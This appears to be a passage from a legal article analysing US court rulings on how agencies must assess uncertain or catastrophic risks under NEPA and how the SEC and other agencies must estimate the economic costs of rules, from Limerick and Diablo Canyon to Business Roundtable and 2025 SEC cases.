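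He also rejected the challengers' view that any risk above zero requires a full impact statement. If a fire would do $100 billion of damage and has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $10,000 a year, which an agency could reasonably call insignificant. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The agency cannot know whether the risk is insignificant until it has at least roughly estimated both the probability and the damage.

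The Commission had also reasoned that leaks from the pools had done little harm to health so far. Sentelle replied that this showed very little about thirty more years of storage, since the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of local conditions "or even sheer luck". For any danger without a disastrous past, a good record is evidence of safety only if future conditions resemble those that produced it. The Commission then wrote a full impact statement, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld its work.

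### Sabotage and terrorism

Sabotage is harder to estimate than equipment failure, which can be studied part by part, because it depends on what someone decides to do. The NRC left sabotage out of its risk estimates for Limerick, saying that calculating the risk was beyond the state of the art. A witness for the challengers pointed to at least eleven acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981. Becker still upheld the omission because the challengers had not proposed a meaningful method of assessing the risk. He thought that sending the issue back without one would produce a "standardless proceeding".

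Judge Anthony Scirica dissented. He could find no law that allowed the Commission to ignore a risk because it could not quantify the risk. He argued that once an agency treats a danger as significant, it must find some way to consider it or prove that it cannot. He noted that the Commission's own policy on severe accidents recommended expert judgment where data were poor, expressed either as subjective probabilities or as a description of how an accident might unfold.

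In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), about a proposed storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the Ninth Circuit adopted much of Scirica's reasoning. The NRC had refused to study a terrorist attack under NEPA, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the licence, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets.

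The court rejected all four as grounds for a blanket refusal. It found the Commission's position hard to reconcile with the "top to bottom" security review the Commission began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The judges held that the Commission did not need the numerical probability of a particular attack. It could examine likely methods and weapons, the site's weak points, and how much radiation each kind of attack might release, as it already did for other purposes. It could keep sensitive findings secret, but it could not use secrecy as a reason to skip the study.

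Three years later the Third Circuit (2009) disagreed in a case about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. The state wanted the NRC to study an attack from the air before it renewed the plant's licence for twenty years. The court held that renewing the licence did not have a "reasonably close causal relationship" with the effects of an attack, because terrorists would have to act and the agencies responsible for stopping them would have to fail. It also found that the NRC had already addressed the environmental effects in its general and site-specific statements. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called the ruling on causation troubling and objected that the court had not even acknowledged the purposes of NEPA.

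The Third Circuit's reasoning is hard to accept when the danger is deliberate misuse. Every such disaster requires a wrongdoer, and a plant full of radioactive material gives that person a target. But the ruling shows why an agency should explain both how bad an attack would be and how its action would change the danger. Similarly, in the benzene case, OSHA had to find that its standard would reduce a significant risk.

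The Ninth Circuit's approach was less burdensome than it first appeared. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon, and in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, Judge Sidney Thomas (2011) rejected both a challenge to it and the challengers' claim to a closed hearing where they could see secret security information. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the US Navy had to consider terrorism before redeveloping a site in San Diego, but upheld the Navy's conclusion that the environmental impact would not be significant.

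### Gas trains without a safety history

The recent court case that deals most fully with a disaster that has not happened is about liquefied natural gas, which is methane cooled to -260°F. If it leaks, it can burn at 2,426°F or spread along the ground as a freezing, flammable cloud. Companies moved it mostly by pipeline and truck until 2020, when the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) allowed it in railway tank cars without a special permit. PHMSA found that the change would have no significant environmental impact and wrote no impact statement. Environmental groups, fourteen states, the District of Columbia and the Puyallup Tribe sued.

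PHMSA relied on the "excellent safety record" of the DOT-113, a double-walled car that had carried other very cold liquids for fifty years. It counted 14 times when these cars were damaged in transit between 1980 and 2017. Both tanks broke open in three of those cases, and valves or fittings failed in three more. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, answered that too few of the cars were in use for this record to prove much. Long trains of these cars carrying flammable gas had no operating history, and PHMSA did not know how often trains carrying the gas would derail.

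The rule did not limit the number of gas cars in a train, although PHMSA knew that one company planned to run 80. Environmental groups calculated that 22 cars would hold as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The rule also set no binding speed limit, and PHMSA relied instead on a voluntary industry limit of 50 miles per hour for trains with at least 20 carloads of hazardous material. The rule did require thicker and stronger outer tanks, remote monitoring, and better brakes on trains with many gas cars.

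In *Sierra Club v. United States Department of Transportation*, decided on 17 January 2025, the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule. Judge Florence Pan held that PHMSA should have written an impact statement, citing two derailments. In 2011 a train derailed at 46 miles per hour in Kansas, and two cars of ethylene broke open and burned. In the 2014 derailment, in Louisiana, a car carrying argon, which does not burn, broke open. Because two breaches had occurred within four years, she considered a third neither remote nor speculative. She contrasted this with the *Carolina* case, where the court had treated odds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as remote.

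Nobody was hurt in either derailment, but Pan gave this little weight because each had involved only two or three cars and a different cargo. She cited Sentelle's warning about luck. PHMSA's safety measures were not enough to uphold the rule either. In the agency's comparison of similar derailments, thicker tanks had 62 to 69 percent fewer punctures, but a quarter of the thicker tanks were still breached. PHMSA had not explained why this was good enough when one burning car might set off others.

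Pan moved rather quickly from the chance of a breach to the chance of a catastrophe. Two breaches are good evidence that another car will break open, but much weaker evidence of how often a breach would lead to a chain of explosions in a populated place. Still, PHMSA had found only that an accident had a "low probability" and could have serious consequences, which was not enough to dismiss the risk. No company had shipped gas under the rule, because PHMSA had suspended the rule in 2023. The court therefore required a study of a large disaster that had never happened, using evidence from smaller accidents with other cargoes.

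### What *Seven County* changed

Four months later, on 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to be less demanding in NEPA cases. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal railway board had written an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit still found it inadequate, partly because the board had not fully studied the additional oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on how much to study and in what detail, as long as their choices are reasonable.

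This makes it harder to attack a study for lack of depth. Sentelle's demand that the NRC look more closely at future leaks, for instance, would now be harder to justify. Kavanaugh also held that a flaw in an impact statement does not necessarily justify cancelling a project, at least without reason to think a better statement might have changed the agency's mind. Pan had treated vacatur as the ordinary remedy, and the government had not asked for anything else, though an agency in a future case probably would.

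The decision also strengthens the Third Circuit's side of the dispute over terrorism, because Kavanaugh emphasised that an agency's action must be a close enough cause of the harm. It does not settle the dispute, because the board could leave out drilling and refining as separate projects that it did not regulate, whereas an attack on a reactor would release radiation from the plant that the NRC licenses.

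*Sierra Club* is easier to distinguish. A derailment of gas cars would result directly from letting them run, and PHMSA regulates those cars. PHMSA had also written no impact statement, so Pan was not asking it to expand an already long study. An agency still looks vulnerable if it mentions a catastrophe and dismisses it without giving a reason. But the wider legal setting has become less favourable to challengers. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, one of which had long required agencies to consider unlikely but catastrophic effects where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

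### From a duty to study to a costly rule

These cases give some support to an agency that wants to impose a costly safety rule. If an agency may not ignore an unquantified disaster when it approves a project, it should probably be allowed to consider one when it tightens a rule. *State Farm* applies the same test to an agency's reasoning whether the agency tightens or loosens a rule. A firm challenging the rule should therefore not win merely by showing that nobody has measured how often the disaster would occur.

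The firm can still argue that the danger does not justify the expense, and NEPA does not settle whether it does. PHMSA lost because it had not written an impact statement. Pan expressly left the agency to decide, after writing one, "whether the environmental risk is worth taking". An agency must study a risk that is more than remote and potentially serious, but to defend a rule that costs an industry billions of dollars, it may have to show that the risk is large enough to outweigh the cost.

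NEPA also required little of the agencies that lost. For Diablo Canyon and used fuel, they could comply by doing a further study. For Limerick, the NRC completed the missing review of design features and found no significant new information bearing on the plant's licence. The studies may have improved the agencies' understanding, but the rulings did not require them to improve safety.

The evidence was also better than it would be for a wholly new danger, because judges could point to Three Mile Island, the attacks of 2001, leaking pools and broken tank cars. An agency without such events could still use the method the Ninth Circuit described, setting out how a disaster might begin, which safeguards might fail and what damage would follow. A court could review that account, which could also supply the damage figure for a break-even analysis. The account would not show the disaster's probability,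 but after *Limerick* a court might accept that no one can estimate it.

*Union of Concerned Scientists* goes further, because it lets an agency impose a safety measure without showing that the benefits exceed the cost. But that power comes from the words "adequate protection" in a nuclear energy statute. Congress chose those words for an industry whose dangers it took very seriously. In 1954 a Senate committee wrote of "grave threats to the very existence of civilization". An agency whose statute requires it to do what is "appropriate", or to consider economic effects, cannot rely on the nuclear rule simply because the disaster it fears would be equally large.

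## The proxy-access decision and the SEC's earlier defeats, 2005 to 2011

Congress requires the SEC to consider the economic effects of its rules. Between 2005 and 2011, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency in four cases over how it had considered those effects. The rules concerned mutual funds, annuities and corporate elections, not risks to life, but firms came to cite the decisions routinely when arguing that an agency must estimate what its rule will cost.

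### How "consider" became "determine"

The duty comes from the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. When the SEC must decide whether a rule it is making serves the public interest, it must consider investor protection and whether the rule "will promote efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Capital formation roughly means businesses raising money to invest. The provision does not define these terms or require the SEC to quantify the effects.

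The SEC had opposed the provision as redundant because it had voluntarily published cost-benefit sections since the 1970s. Afterwards it added a section on the three statutory terms to each rule, but Kraus and Raso found that in many proposals the section only contained an invitation for public comment. Because the SEC never defined the terms, the courts were free to decide what they meant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who had once run OIRA, wrote two of the four opinions. He had asked the SEC to weigh benefits against costs before the Act existed, in a 1993 case about professional traders.

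The decisive change came in a dispute over mutual funds, which pool investors' money and usually have an outside adviser manage it. After a series of scandals, the SEC adopted a rule in 2004 for funds that engaged in certain transactions from which the adviser might profit at investors' expense. The rule required these funds to have an independent chair and a board with at least 75 percent independent directors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, sued.

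In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2005), Ginsburg accepted the SEC's reasons for adopting the rule. None of the abuses the agency had documented involved the transactions the rule covered, so the rule was a precaution. He found nothing in the statute that barred a precautionary rule, and wrote that an agency "need not—indeed cannot—base its every action upon empirical data".

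Ginsburg let the SEC rely on its judgment about benefits but was much stricter about costs, which it had to estimate. The SEC had said that it could not reliably estimate the cost of the 75 percent condition, because funds could meet it in three different ways. It had also said that it could not estimate how many extra staff an independent chair might hire. Ginsburg replied that it could have given a range for the cost of the condition and estimated the staffing cost for a single fund. He accepted that uncertainty limits what the SEC can do, but held that it "does not excuse" the agency from determining a rule's economic effects as best it can. The SEC must choose the most plausible of competing estimates and "hazard a guess", even an imprecise one.

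Kraus and Raso object that the opinion turned a mild instruction to "consider" into a duty to "determine". Ginsburg took the phrase about guessing from a 2004 case on tired truck drivers, in which Congress had told an agency to deal with a particular recording device. Efficiency and competition are much broader subjects than a recording device, and a court can always name one more effect that the SEC should have studied.

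The court returned the rule to the SEC, whose chairman was about to resign. Eight days later the agency reaffirmed both conditions, this time calculating that the extra independent directors would cost each fund between $4,779 and $37,500 a year in pay. It called the total costs minimal. But it had taken its main assumptions from privately produced bulletins and an industry survey that were not in the record. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), Judge Judith Rogers held that the SEC should have let the public comment on this material. The Chamber had to show only that it had something useful to say about the figures, not that they were wrong. The court gave the SEC 90 days to reconsider, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*. Kraus and Raso report that the comments that followed confirmed that the costs were slight, but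 by then the SEC had a new chairman and did not propose the rule again.

The next case concerned indexed annuities. A buyer pays premiums to an insurer and later receives payments that depend partly on a stock index, with a guaranteed minimum. State insurance regulators already supervised these products when the SEC decided that federal securities law should cover them too. In *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), Chief Judge David Sentelle accepted the SEC's reading of the law but rejected its economic analysis.

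The SEC had predicted more competition because its rule would settle an unclear legal question. Sentelle pointed out that any rule would settle it, including one that left these annuities to the states. The SEC had also predicted that buyers would be better informed, but it had not examined how well informed they already were under state law. Without that baseline, it could not tell whether its rule would improve anything. The SEC argued in court that the Act had not required an analysis of this rule. Sentelle, citing *Chenery*, held the agency to the analysis it had published. The court sent the rule back without cancelling it in July 2009, then cancelled it a year later, as the Congressional Research Service's *Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 151A and Annuities* recounts. Congress then took away the SEC's authority over these products.

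### The proxy-access rule

Shareholders elect a public company's directors, mostly by proxy, sending in a form instead of attending the annual meeting. The company distributes the form, which lists only the candidates the current directors have chosen. A shareholder who prefers someone else must prepare and send out separate materials, in what is called a proxy contest. The SEC first discussed in 1942 opening the company's form to shareholders' candidates, according to Hayden and Bodie's *The Bizarre Law and Economics of Business Roundtable v. SEC*. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, expressly authorised the SEC to do so. The agency adopted Rule 14a-11 soon afterwards by three votes to two.

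To use the rule, a shareholder or group had to have held at least 3 percent of the company's voting power for three years and keep the shares until the meeting. The company had to include their candidate in its materials, with a supporting statement of up to 500 words. Shareholders could fill no more than a quarter of the board this way (or one seat, if a quarter came to less) and could not use the rule to take control of the company.

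The SEC estimated that 51 companies a year would receive such nominations, 45 of them ordinary companies and six investment companies such as mutual funds. Its original estimate of 269 was for a draft that required only one year of ownership. Shareholders would save about $18,000 in printing and postage in a typical contest. The SEC placed more weight on the prospect that directors who were easier to replace would run their companies better, though it could not easily measure this benefit.

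The Chamber sued again, together with the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. Their lawyer, Eugene Scalia, had argued all three earlier cases. In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), a unanimous panel vacated the rule. Ginsburg wrote for the panel that the SEC had "failed once again" to assess a rule's economic effects adequately.

### What was wrong with the analysis

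Ginsburg began with the money that companies would spend opposing shareholders' candidates. The Chamber had reported that recent proxy contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC answered that costs might be lower, partly because directors' legal duties might discourage them from spending company money on a contest. Ginsburg called this speculation. The SEC had no example of a board holding back for that reason, and a committee of the American Bar Association had told it that those duties would compel boards to oppose a candidate they thought inferior. The SEC also said that the ownership conditions would limit the number of nominations, but fewer nominations would not make each contest less expensive.

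The SEC could have made at least a crude estimate. If all 45 ordinary companies fought one contest a year at the costs the Chamber reported, they would spend between $36 million and $630 million. That range might have been too wide to help the SEC much. But the D.C. Circuit faulted the agency for neither estimating the costs nor explaining why it could not, even though records of spending in earlier contests were "readily available".

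The court then turned to the benefits. Commenters had submitted many studies suggesting that dissident directors harm companies. In one, companies where dissidents won seats did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers over the next two years. The SEC discounted these studies, citing later research and flaws in their methods. It relied instead on two others that Ginsburg found "relatively unpersuasive", one of which the SEC had admitted was difficult to interpret. Since the SEC described the evidence as mixed at best, the court held that it had not supported its conclusion that the rule would improve performance.

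The SEC also made a mistake about which costs to count. It acknowledged that contests distract managers, but attributed this cost to state law, which already gave shareholders the right to nominate directors. Ginsburg called that reasoning illogical because it ignored marginal cost, meaning the cost the rule adds. If a company would have one contest in ten years without the rule and three with it, the rule causes the distraction from the two extra contests, whatever law created the right to nominate. The SEC did not apply the same reasoning to the benefits of more contests, which it attributed to the rule.

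The SEC made a similar mistake about how often shareholders would use the rule. Ginsburg saw no clear conflict between the estimates of 51 and 269, because the final conditions were tighter. But the SEC assumed light use when it described the costs, while for the benefits it cited comments predicting heavy use, including a survey in which about 15 percent of listed companies expected a nomination. It also never estimated how many of the new nominations would replace traditional contests. If 30 of the 45 nominations did so, the rule would add only 15 contests, and most of its costs and benefits would depend on those 15.

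Business groups had warned that union and government pension funds would threaten to nominate directors to win concessions, such as better benefits for unionised workers. The SEC said that a shareholder who had held 3 percent for three years was less likely to act against the company's interests, and that other shareholders could see who was behind a nomination. The court found this response inadequate because commenters had identified these funds as the investors most likely to use the rule, and a company could incur costs even if a fund's candidate lost.

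Ginsburg addressed investment companies separately so that the SEC would not repeat its errors in a new version of the rule. Federal law already gives these companies' shareholders extra protection, such as a vote on the contract with the fund's adviser, and the SEC had barely explained what the rule would add. The rule might also cost investment companies more, because many funds share a board. In a recent survey, 81 percent of fund families had one board for all their funds, and electing a dissident at a single fund would force that board to hold separate meetings. The SEC replied that this would happen only if shareholders elected a dissident. The D.C. Circuit took this to mean that the rule would cost nothing if nobody used it successfully, and called that "an unutterably mindless reason" for applying the rule to investment companies.

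### Did the court go too far?

Much of the opinion is hard to fault as ordinary review under *State Farm*. A judge does not need to be an economist to see that an agency cannot assume a rule will be used often when estimating its benefits and rarely when estimating its costs. The SEC had also known since 2005 that it had to estimate costs where it could. In a student note in the Virginia Law Review, *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, Guynn (2013) observes that financial agencies' analyses typically read as if lawyers had written them to support a "precooked conclusion". On this view, agencies had little reason to do better until a court was willing to strike down a rule over poor analysis.

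The court's treatment of the studies is much harder to defend. Under *State Farm*, an agency that explains why it prefers some evidence should usually win, even if the judges would have preferred the rest. Guynn thinks the court appears to have reviewed whether the SEC weighed costs and benefits correctly, not just rationally. A Columbia student note, *Business Roundtable and Judicial Scrutiny* (2012), likens the court's review to deciding the question afresh. A Harvard Law Review note that Hayden and Bodie quote goes further and concludes that the court's standard "all but bars contested reforms". Kraus and Raso argue that the court's criticism of the SEC's evidence was unfounded under any standard, and point out that the SEC cited more than two dozen papers in its analysis.

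Ginsburg's own 2005 opinion supports these critics. In that case, the Chamber complained that the SEC had brushed aside a study of independent chairs commissioned by Fidelity, a large fund manager. Ginsburg upheld the SEC's treatment of the study because the agency had identified its limitations, as it also claimed to have done with the contrary studies in 2011. The change is partly explained by the SEC's different justifications for the two rules. In 2005 it said that an independent chair had benefits apart from a fund's performance, so a study of performance could not settle the matter. In 2011 it predicted better performance and higher share values, and the studies bore directly on that prediction. Even so, the court could have asked whether the SEC's reasons for discounting the contrary studies were rational, but it did not examine those reasons.

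Hayden and Bodie also object to the economics, arguing that the court dwelt on costs that any working electoral system has, such as campaigning, and ignored the value of giving shareholders a real choice. That choice is valuable partly because it makes directors more careful with other people's money, even at companies where no contest takes place. The law professor Jill Fisch, in *The Long Road Back* (2012), agrees that the rule was flawed but doubts that better cost-benefit analysis would have fixed it.

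A broader criticism is that the data needed for such analysis rarely exist for financial rules. Share prices are plentiful, but they do not show what a rule caused. Dissidents tend to target companies already in trouble, so poor results after a contest may reflect that trouble rather than the new directors. A rule can also change how people behave, which makes past contests a weak guide to future ones. This criticism is a good response to the court's demand for proof of better performance, but a weak response to its demand for an estimate of campaign spending, because companies had already recorded that spending.

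The SEC did not ask the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to review the decision. In March 2012 its economists and lawyers issued internal guidance on economic analysis, which Kraus and Raso say consolidated reforms that had begun long before the ruling. The guidance brought the SEC closer to the method that OIRA expects of other agencies. Staff were to describe how competitive and efficient a market already was, as a baseline, and to consider the rule's overall effect on economic efficiency. Kraus and Raso welcomed the guidance as an earnest attempt to reconcile difficult cases with ordinary economics, but they wanted the commissioners themselves to adopt a version after public comment. Before *Loper Bright*, courts would have given that version more deference.

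### Agencies without the SEC's statute

Ginsburg called the SEC's duty "unique" and based the demand for cost estimates on it. "Unique" was a slight exaggeration, since Guynn notes that Congress in 2000 told the agency that regulates futures markets to consider costs and benefits. But many agencies have no comparable instruction. When private colleges relied on *Business Roundtable* in a challenge to the Department of Education, the D.C. Circuit called the case "easily distinguishable". An agency without such a statute could still lose under *State Farm* for contradicting itself or leaving serious comments unanswered. Challengers continue to cite *Business Roundtable* heavily, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. SEC Eighth Circuit* cites it on thirteen pages.

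The case also involved no catastrophe. Companies hold elections every year, and some had reported what they spent on contested ones, so Ginsburg had no reason to decide what an agency must do when the event it fears has never occurred. He did fault the SEC for failing to quantify costs "or to explain why those costs could not be quantified", which suggests that a good explanation can sometimes replace a number. An agency regulating an unprecedented danger could seldom offer such an explanation for compliance costs, because firms usually know what equipment, tests and staff cost. It could much more plausibly offer one for the probability of the disaster.

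The court's handling of conflicting studies is the greater threat to such an agency. Experts often disagree about whether an unprecedented disaster is likely, and a judge who followed *Business Roundtable* closely might call their evidence mixed and strike down the rule. The agency's best defense would be to cite the 2005 decision, which let the SEC act as a precaution and rely on informed judgment. The agency would have a better chance if it claimed only to reduce a serious but uncertain risk than if it promised, as the SEC had, a measurable improvement that the available studies might contradict.

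## When an agency cannot supply a number: rulings from 2004 to 2025

*Business Roundtable* suggested that an agency may sometimes explain why it has no estimate instead of supplying one. In eight appeals court decisions on this question, agencies tended to win when they explained why nobody had the missing number, and to lose when they could have obtained the data or when they counted an effect as zero because they could not measure it.

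### Uncertain effects counted as zero

In 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which limits truck drivers' hours, raised the daily driving limit from ten hours to eleven and lengthened the required break from eight hours to ten. Safety groups thought the rule was too lax. The D.C. Circuit vacated it in *Public Citizen v. FMCSA* (2004) because the agency had not discussed drivers' health, even though a statute requires it to ensure that driving does not harm their physical condition. The agency's lawyers argued that it had considered health throughout the rulemaking by examining whether tired drivers crash. The court held that the agency had to address drivers' health separately because Congress had listed it separately from road safety.

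The judges also criticised the agency's cost-benefit analysis, although this was not necessary to the result. Studies suggested that the risk of a crash rises with hours at the wheel. The agency thought the size of this effect too uncertain and left it out of its model, which therefore treated the eleventh hour of driving as no more dangerous than the first. The D.C. Circuit said that uncertainty about the size of an effect did not justify disregarding it entirely. Judge Ginsburg drew on the opinion a year later when he told the SEC to hazard a guess. FMCSA eventually restored the eleven-hour limit with a fuller explanation.

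The Ninth Circuit made similar reasoning part of its holding in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). NHTSA was setting fuel-economy standards for light trucks under a 1975 statute that calls for the "maximum feasible" level. The statute does not mention cost-benefit analysis, but NHTSA chose to rely on it. The agency assigned dollar values to fuel savings, congestion, noise and ordinary air pollution, but none to cutting carbon dioxide, because published estimates of the damage varied so widely. The court said the value was "certainly not zero". Because NHTSA had monetised other uncertain effects, it could not leave out this one and then claim that stricter standards cost more than they were worth. The court sent the standards back and told NHTSA to write new ones.

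Suppose a stricter standard would cost $1 billion, produce $940 million in fuel savings and other measured benefits, and prevent 20 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. If those reductions are valued at zero, the costs exceed the benefits by $60 million. At $3 a ton, costs and benefits are equal, and at any higher value the benefits are greater. NHTSA could therefore see that using zero could determine whether the standard passed a cost-benefit test, even without knowing the true value of a ton.

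In both cases the challengers wanted a stricter rule. The courts' reasoning should also help an agency that wants to guard against an unprecedented disaster, since leaving the disaster out of the analysis amounts to assuming it will never happen. But FMCSA had studies of fatigue and NHTSA had a range of published carbon values, so neither decision covers an agency that has no estimates.

### Benefits that nobody could measure

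The closest case to that situation concerned financial crises. In 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, required mutual funds trading substantially in those markets to register with it and report on their trading. Its statute, the Commodity Exchange Act, requires it to "consider" costs and benefits under headings such as market integrity and sound risk management. Fund companies and the Chamber of Commerce complained that the CFTC had not quantified how much the data would help prevent another crisis.

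In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld the CFTC's rule. The court wrote that the law does not require an agency "to measure the immeasurable" and found that the CFTC had satisfied its statute by discussing the benefits in words. It added that Congress makes it clear when it wants rigorous quantitative analysis. The court distinguished the case from those the SEC had lost, partly because the CFTC had examined what the SEC already required of the funds covered by the rule and had explained what was missing.

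The CFTC's lack of a number is understandable. Suppose a crisis would cost $10 trillion and better data would reduce its yearly probability by 1 in 100,000. The data would be worth $100 million a year, but no one could detect so small a change in a historical record with only a few crises. The recent 2008 crisis had shown that the harm was real, and the only unknown was how much this particular rule would help.

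A year later the D.C. Circuit applied the same principle to a far more expensive rule. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to make companies investigate and report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. It said it lacked the data to estimate the benefit to people in the Congo.

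In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), Judge Raymond Randolph rejected the challenge to this analysis. The rule's benefits would arise half a world away, in a conflict about which there was little reliable information. Even if the SEC could count the lives saved, he wrote, setting them against dollars would be an "apples-to-bricks comparison". But agencies that use the value of a statistical life routinely make this comparison. His better reason was that Congress had already decided that the rule would do good, so the SEC was not free to conclude that it cost too much. An agency that regulates a catastrophic risk on its own initiative, under a general grant of power, has no such judgment from Congress to rely on. The challengers did win on free speech, over a requirement to describe certain products as not "DRC conflict free".

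### Data the agency asked for and ignored

The Fifth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023) concerned an SEC rule on companies that buy back their own shares. A company may do this because it thinks the shares are underpriced, but a buyback can also help executives whose bonuses depend on earnings per share. A company with $100 million in profit and 50 million shares earns $2.00 a share. If it buys back 2.5 million shares, the same profit comes to about $2.11 a share, which would trigger a bonus set at $2.10. To help investors tell the good motives from the bad, the SEC required companies to report each day's purchases once a quarter and explain why they had made them.

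The SEC was acting under the 1996 provision on efficiency, competition and capital formation. It said it could not quantify most of the effects and invited commenters to send data that might help. Business groups suggested three methods. The SEC could use academic databases on executive pay to see how often bonuses depended on earnings per share. It could use American filings to repeat a British study of buybacks that had triggered bonuses. It could also look at how share prices moved in countries that already required daily reporting. The SEC adopted the rule without addressing these suggestions and repeated that the effects could not be quantified.

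Judge Jerry Smith, who had written the asbestos decision thirty-two years earlier, agreed with the SEC that a statute requiring it to "consider" economic effects does not require it to calculate them. He quoted the D.C. Circuit's CFTC decision and denied that *Business Roundtable* requires quantification whenever it is feasible. But the SEC's only justification for omitting numbers was that they were unavailable, and the suggestions undermined that claim. The SEC's lawyers first discussed the suggestions at oral argument, which was too late under *Chenery*. Smith distinguished a 2021 Supreme Court case in which another agency had repeatedly asked for data and received nothing useful. He concluded that an agency need not create new data but cannot ignore existing data that it has asked for.

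This part of the decision is demanding but fair. The SEC might have answered the suggestions in a few pages, for instance by explaining why British bonuses or foreign share prices were a poor guide to American companies.

Smith's treatment of the benefits is more worrying for an agency that regulates rare harms. The SEC had not shown that companies often made buybacks for bad reasons, and it argued that it did not have to because the mere possibility left investors uncertain. Smith held that this uncertainty mattered only if improper buybacks were "a genuine problem". He had already rejected a free-speech challenge to the same rule, finding that the harm to investors was potentially real and not purely hypothetical, which was enough for the constitutional test for compelled commercial disclosure but not for the APA.

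Smith gave a general reason: "Tolerance of uncertainty varies depending on considerations of likelihood and severity." On its own, this sentence supports an agency that fears an unlikely but enormous disaster, because it counts severity as well as likelihood. But the sentence before it contrasts matters of "low probability or low magnitude" with those of high probability and magnitude. Read literally, that groups a one-in-a-million catastrophe with a frequent but minor harm, and a challenger would certainly rely on that reading. Smith was probably not thinking about catastrophes, though, and a later court could fairly read him as meaning that probability and magnitude should be considered together.

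The SEC had also contradicted itself. It argued that companies disclosed too little because the information was valuable to their competitors, but also that the rule would cost little because the disclosures would not reveal valuable information. The Fifth Circuit gave the SEC thirty days to correct these defects. The SEC missed the deadline, and the court vacated the rule on 19 December (Tonkovic 2023, *Share Repurchase Rule vacated*).

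### Estimates that left something out or went out of date

In two cases from the summer of 2025, the SEC had figures, but they covered too little or were out of date. One involved short selling, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to make both share lending and short selling more transparent. On 13 October 2023, the SEC adopted a rule on each at the same meeting, about seventy-five minutes apart. Its analysis of the short-selling rule took account of the lending rule, but its analysis of the lending rule left out the short-selling rule because, the SEC said, that rule was still only a proposal.

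In the Fifth Circuit's *Natl Assoc Priv Fund Mgr v. SEC* (2025), Judge Cory Wilson called this "a short-cutting fiction". An agency can normally leave proposals out of its baseline because it may never adopt them, but the SEC plainly intended to adopt both rules that day. The SEC warned that including each rule in the other's baseline would count the same effects twice. Wilson answered that the rules applied to different firms, so the short-selling rule's effect on lenders differed from the lending rule's effect on investment managers. An extra burden on lenders might therefore appear in neither analysis.

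The Fifth Circuit stressed that its holding applied only to closely related rules adopted together. It rejected the challenges to the SEC's authority and to each rule on its own, and remanded without vacatur because the SEC could probably justify what it had done. But it told the SEC to "consider and quantify" the combined impact. This instruction is hard to reconcile with Smith's conclusion, under the same statute, that the SEC has no general duty to quantify. The SEC already had figures for each rule, so Wilson may have meant only that it should analyse them together. If the two opinions conflict, the earlier one should prevail, since one Fifth Circuit panel cannot overrule another.

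The court left both rules in force, but the SEC has largely suspended them. Chairman Paul Atkins told staff in September 2025 to evaluate them and recommend changes. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Eyes Changes to Short Sale Rule After Hedge Funds' Court Win* (2025) quotes a securities lawyer who thought the SEC would have to offer a substitute or ask Congress for relief, because Dodd-Frank requires rules on the subject. In December the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2025) postponed compliance. Managers need not report short positions until January 2028, lenders need not report loans until September 2028, and the public will not see the lending data until March 2029, according to Free Writings' *SEC Order Delays Compliance Dates for Securities Lending Reporting* (2025). FindKnowDo's *SEC Delays Compliance for Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules* reports that Commissioner Caroline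 Crenshaw objected that the SEC had gone beyond the court's narrow instruction and was signalling that no one should bother to comply.

The other case concerned the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock trades that the SEC ordered after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the database would cost $37.5 million to $65 million to build and $36.5 million to $55 million a year to run. By the end of 2022 the stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body had spent $518 million building it, and by 2023 it was costing nearly $200 million a year. The SEC then approved a plan for sharing these costs and declined to redo its analysis. The agency said that its 2016 analysis had used the best information available at the time, and that it was now deciding only who should pay.

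Judge Andrew Brasher disagreed in the Eleventh Circuit's *American Securities Association v. SEC* (2025), reasoning that an analysis that was sound in 2016 did not make the 2023 decision reasonable after costs had multiplied. The SEC had added a supplement but did not examine in it whether the higher costs changed the earlier conclusions. Brasher relied only on the APA, not the SEC's own statute, so the holding applies to other agencies too. First estimates for a danger with no track record are likely to be poor, and under this holding an agency should revisit them when it later makes a related decision.

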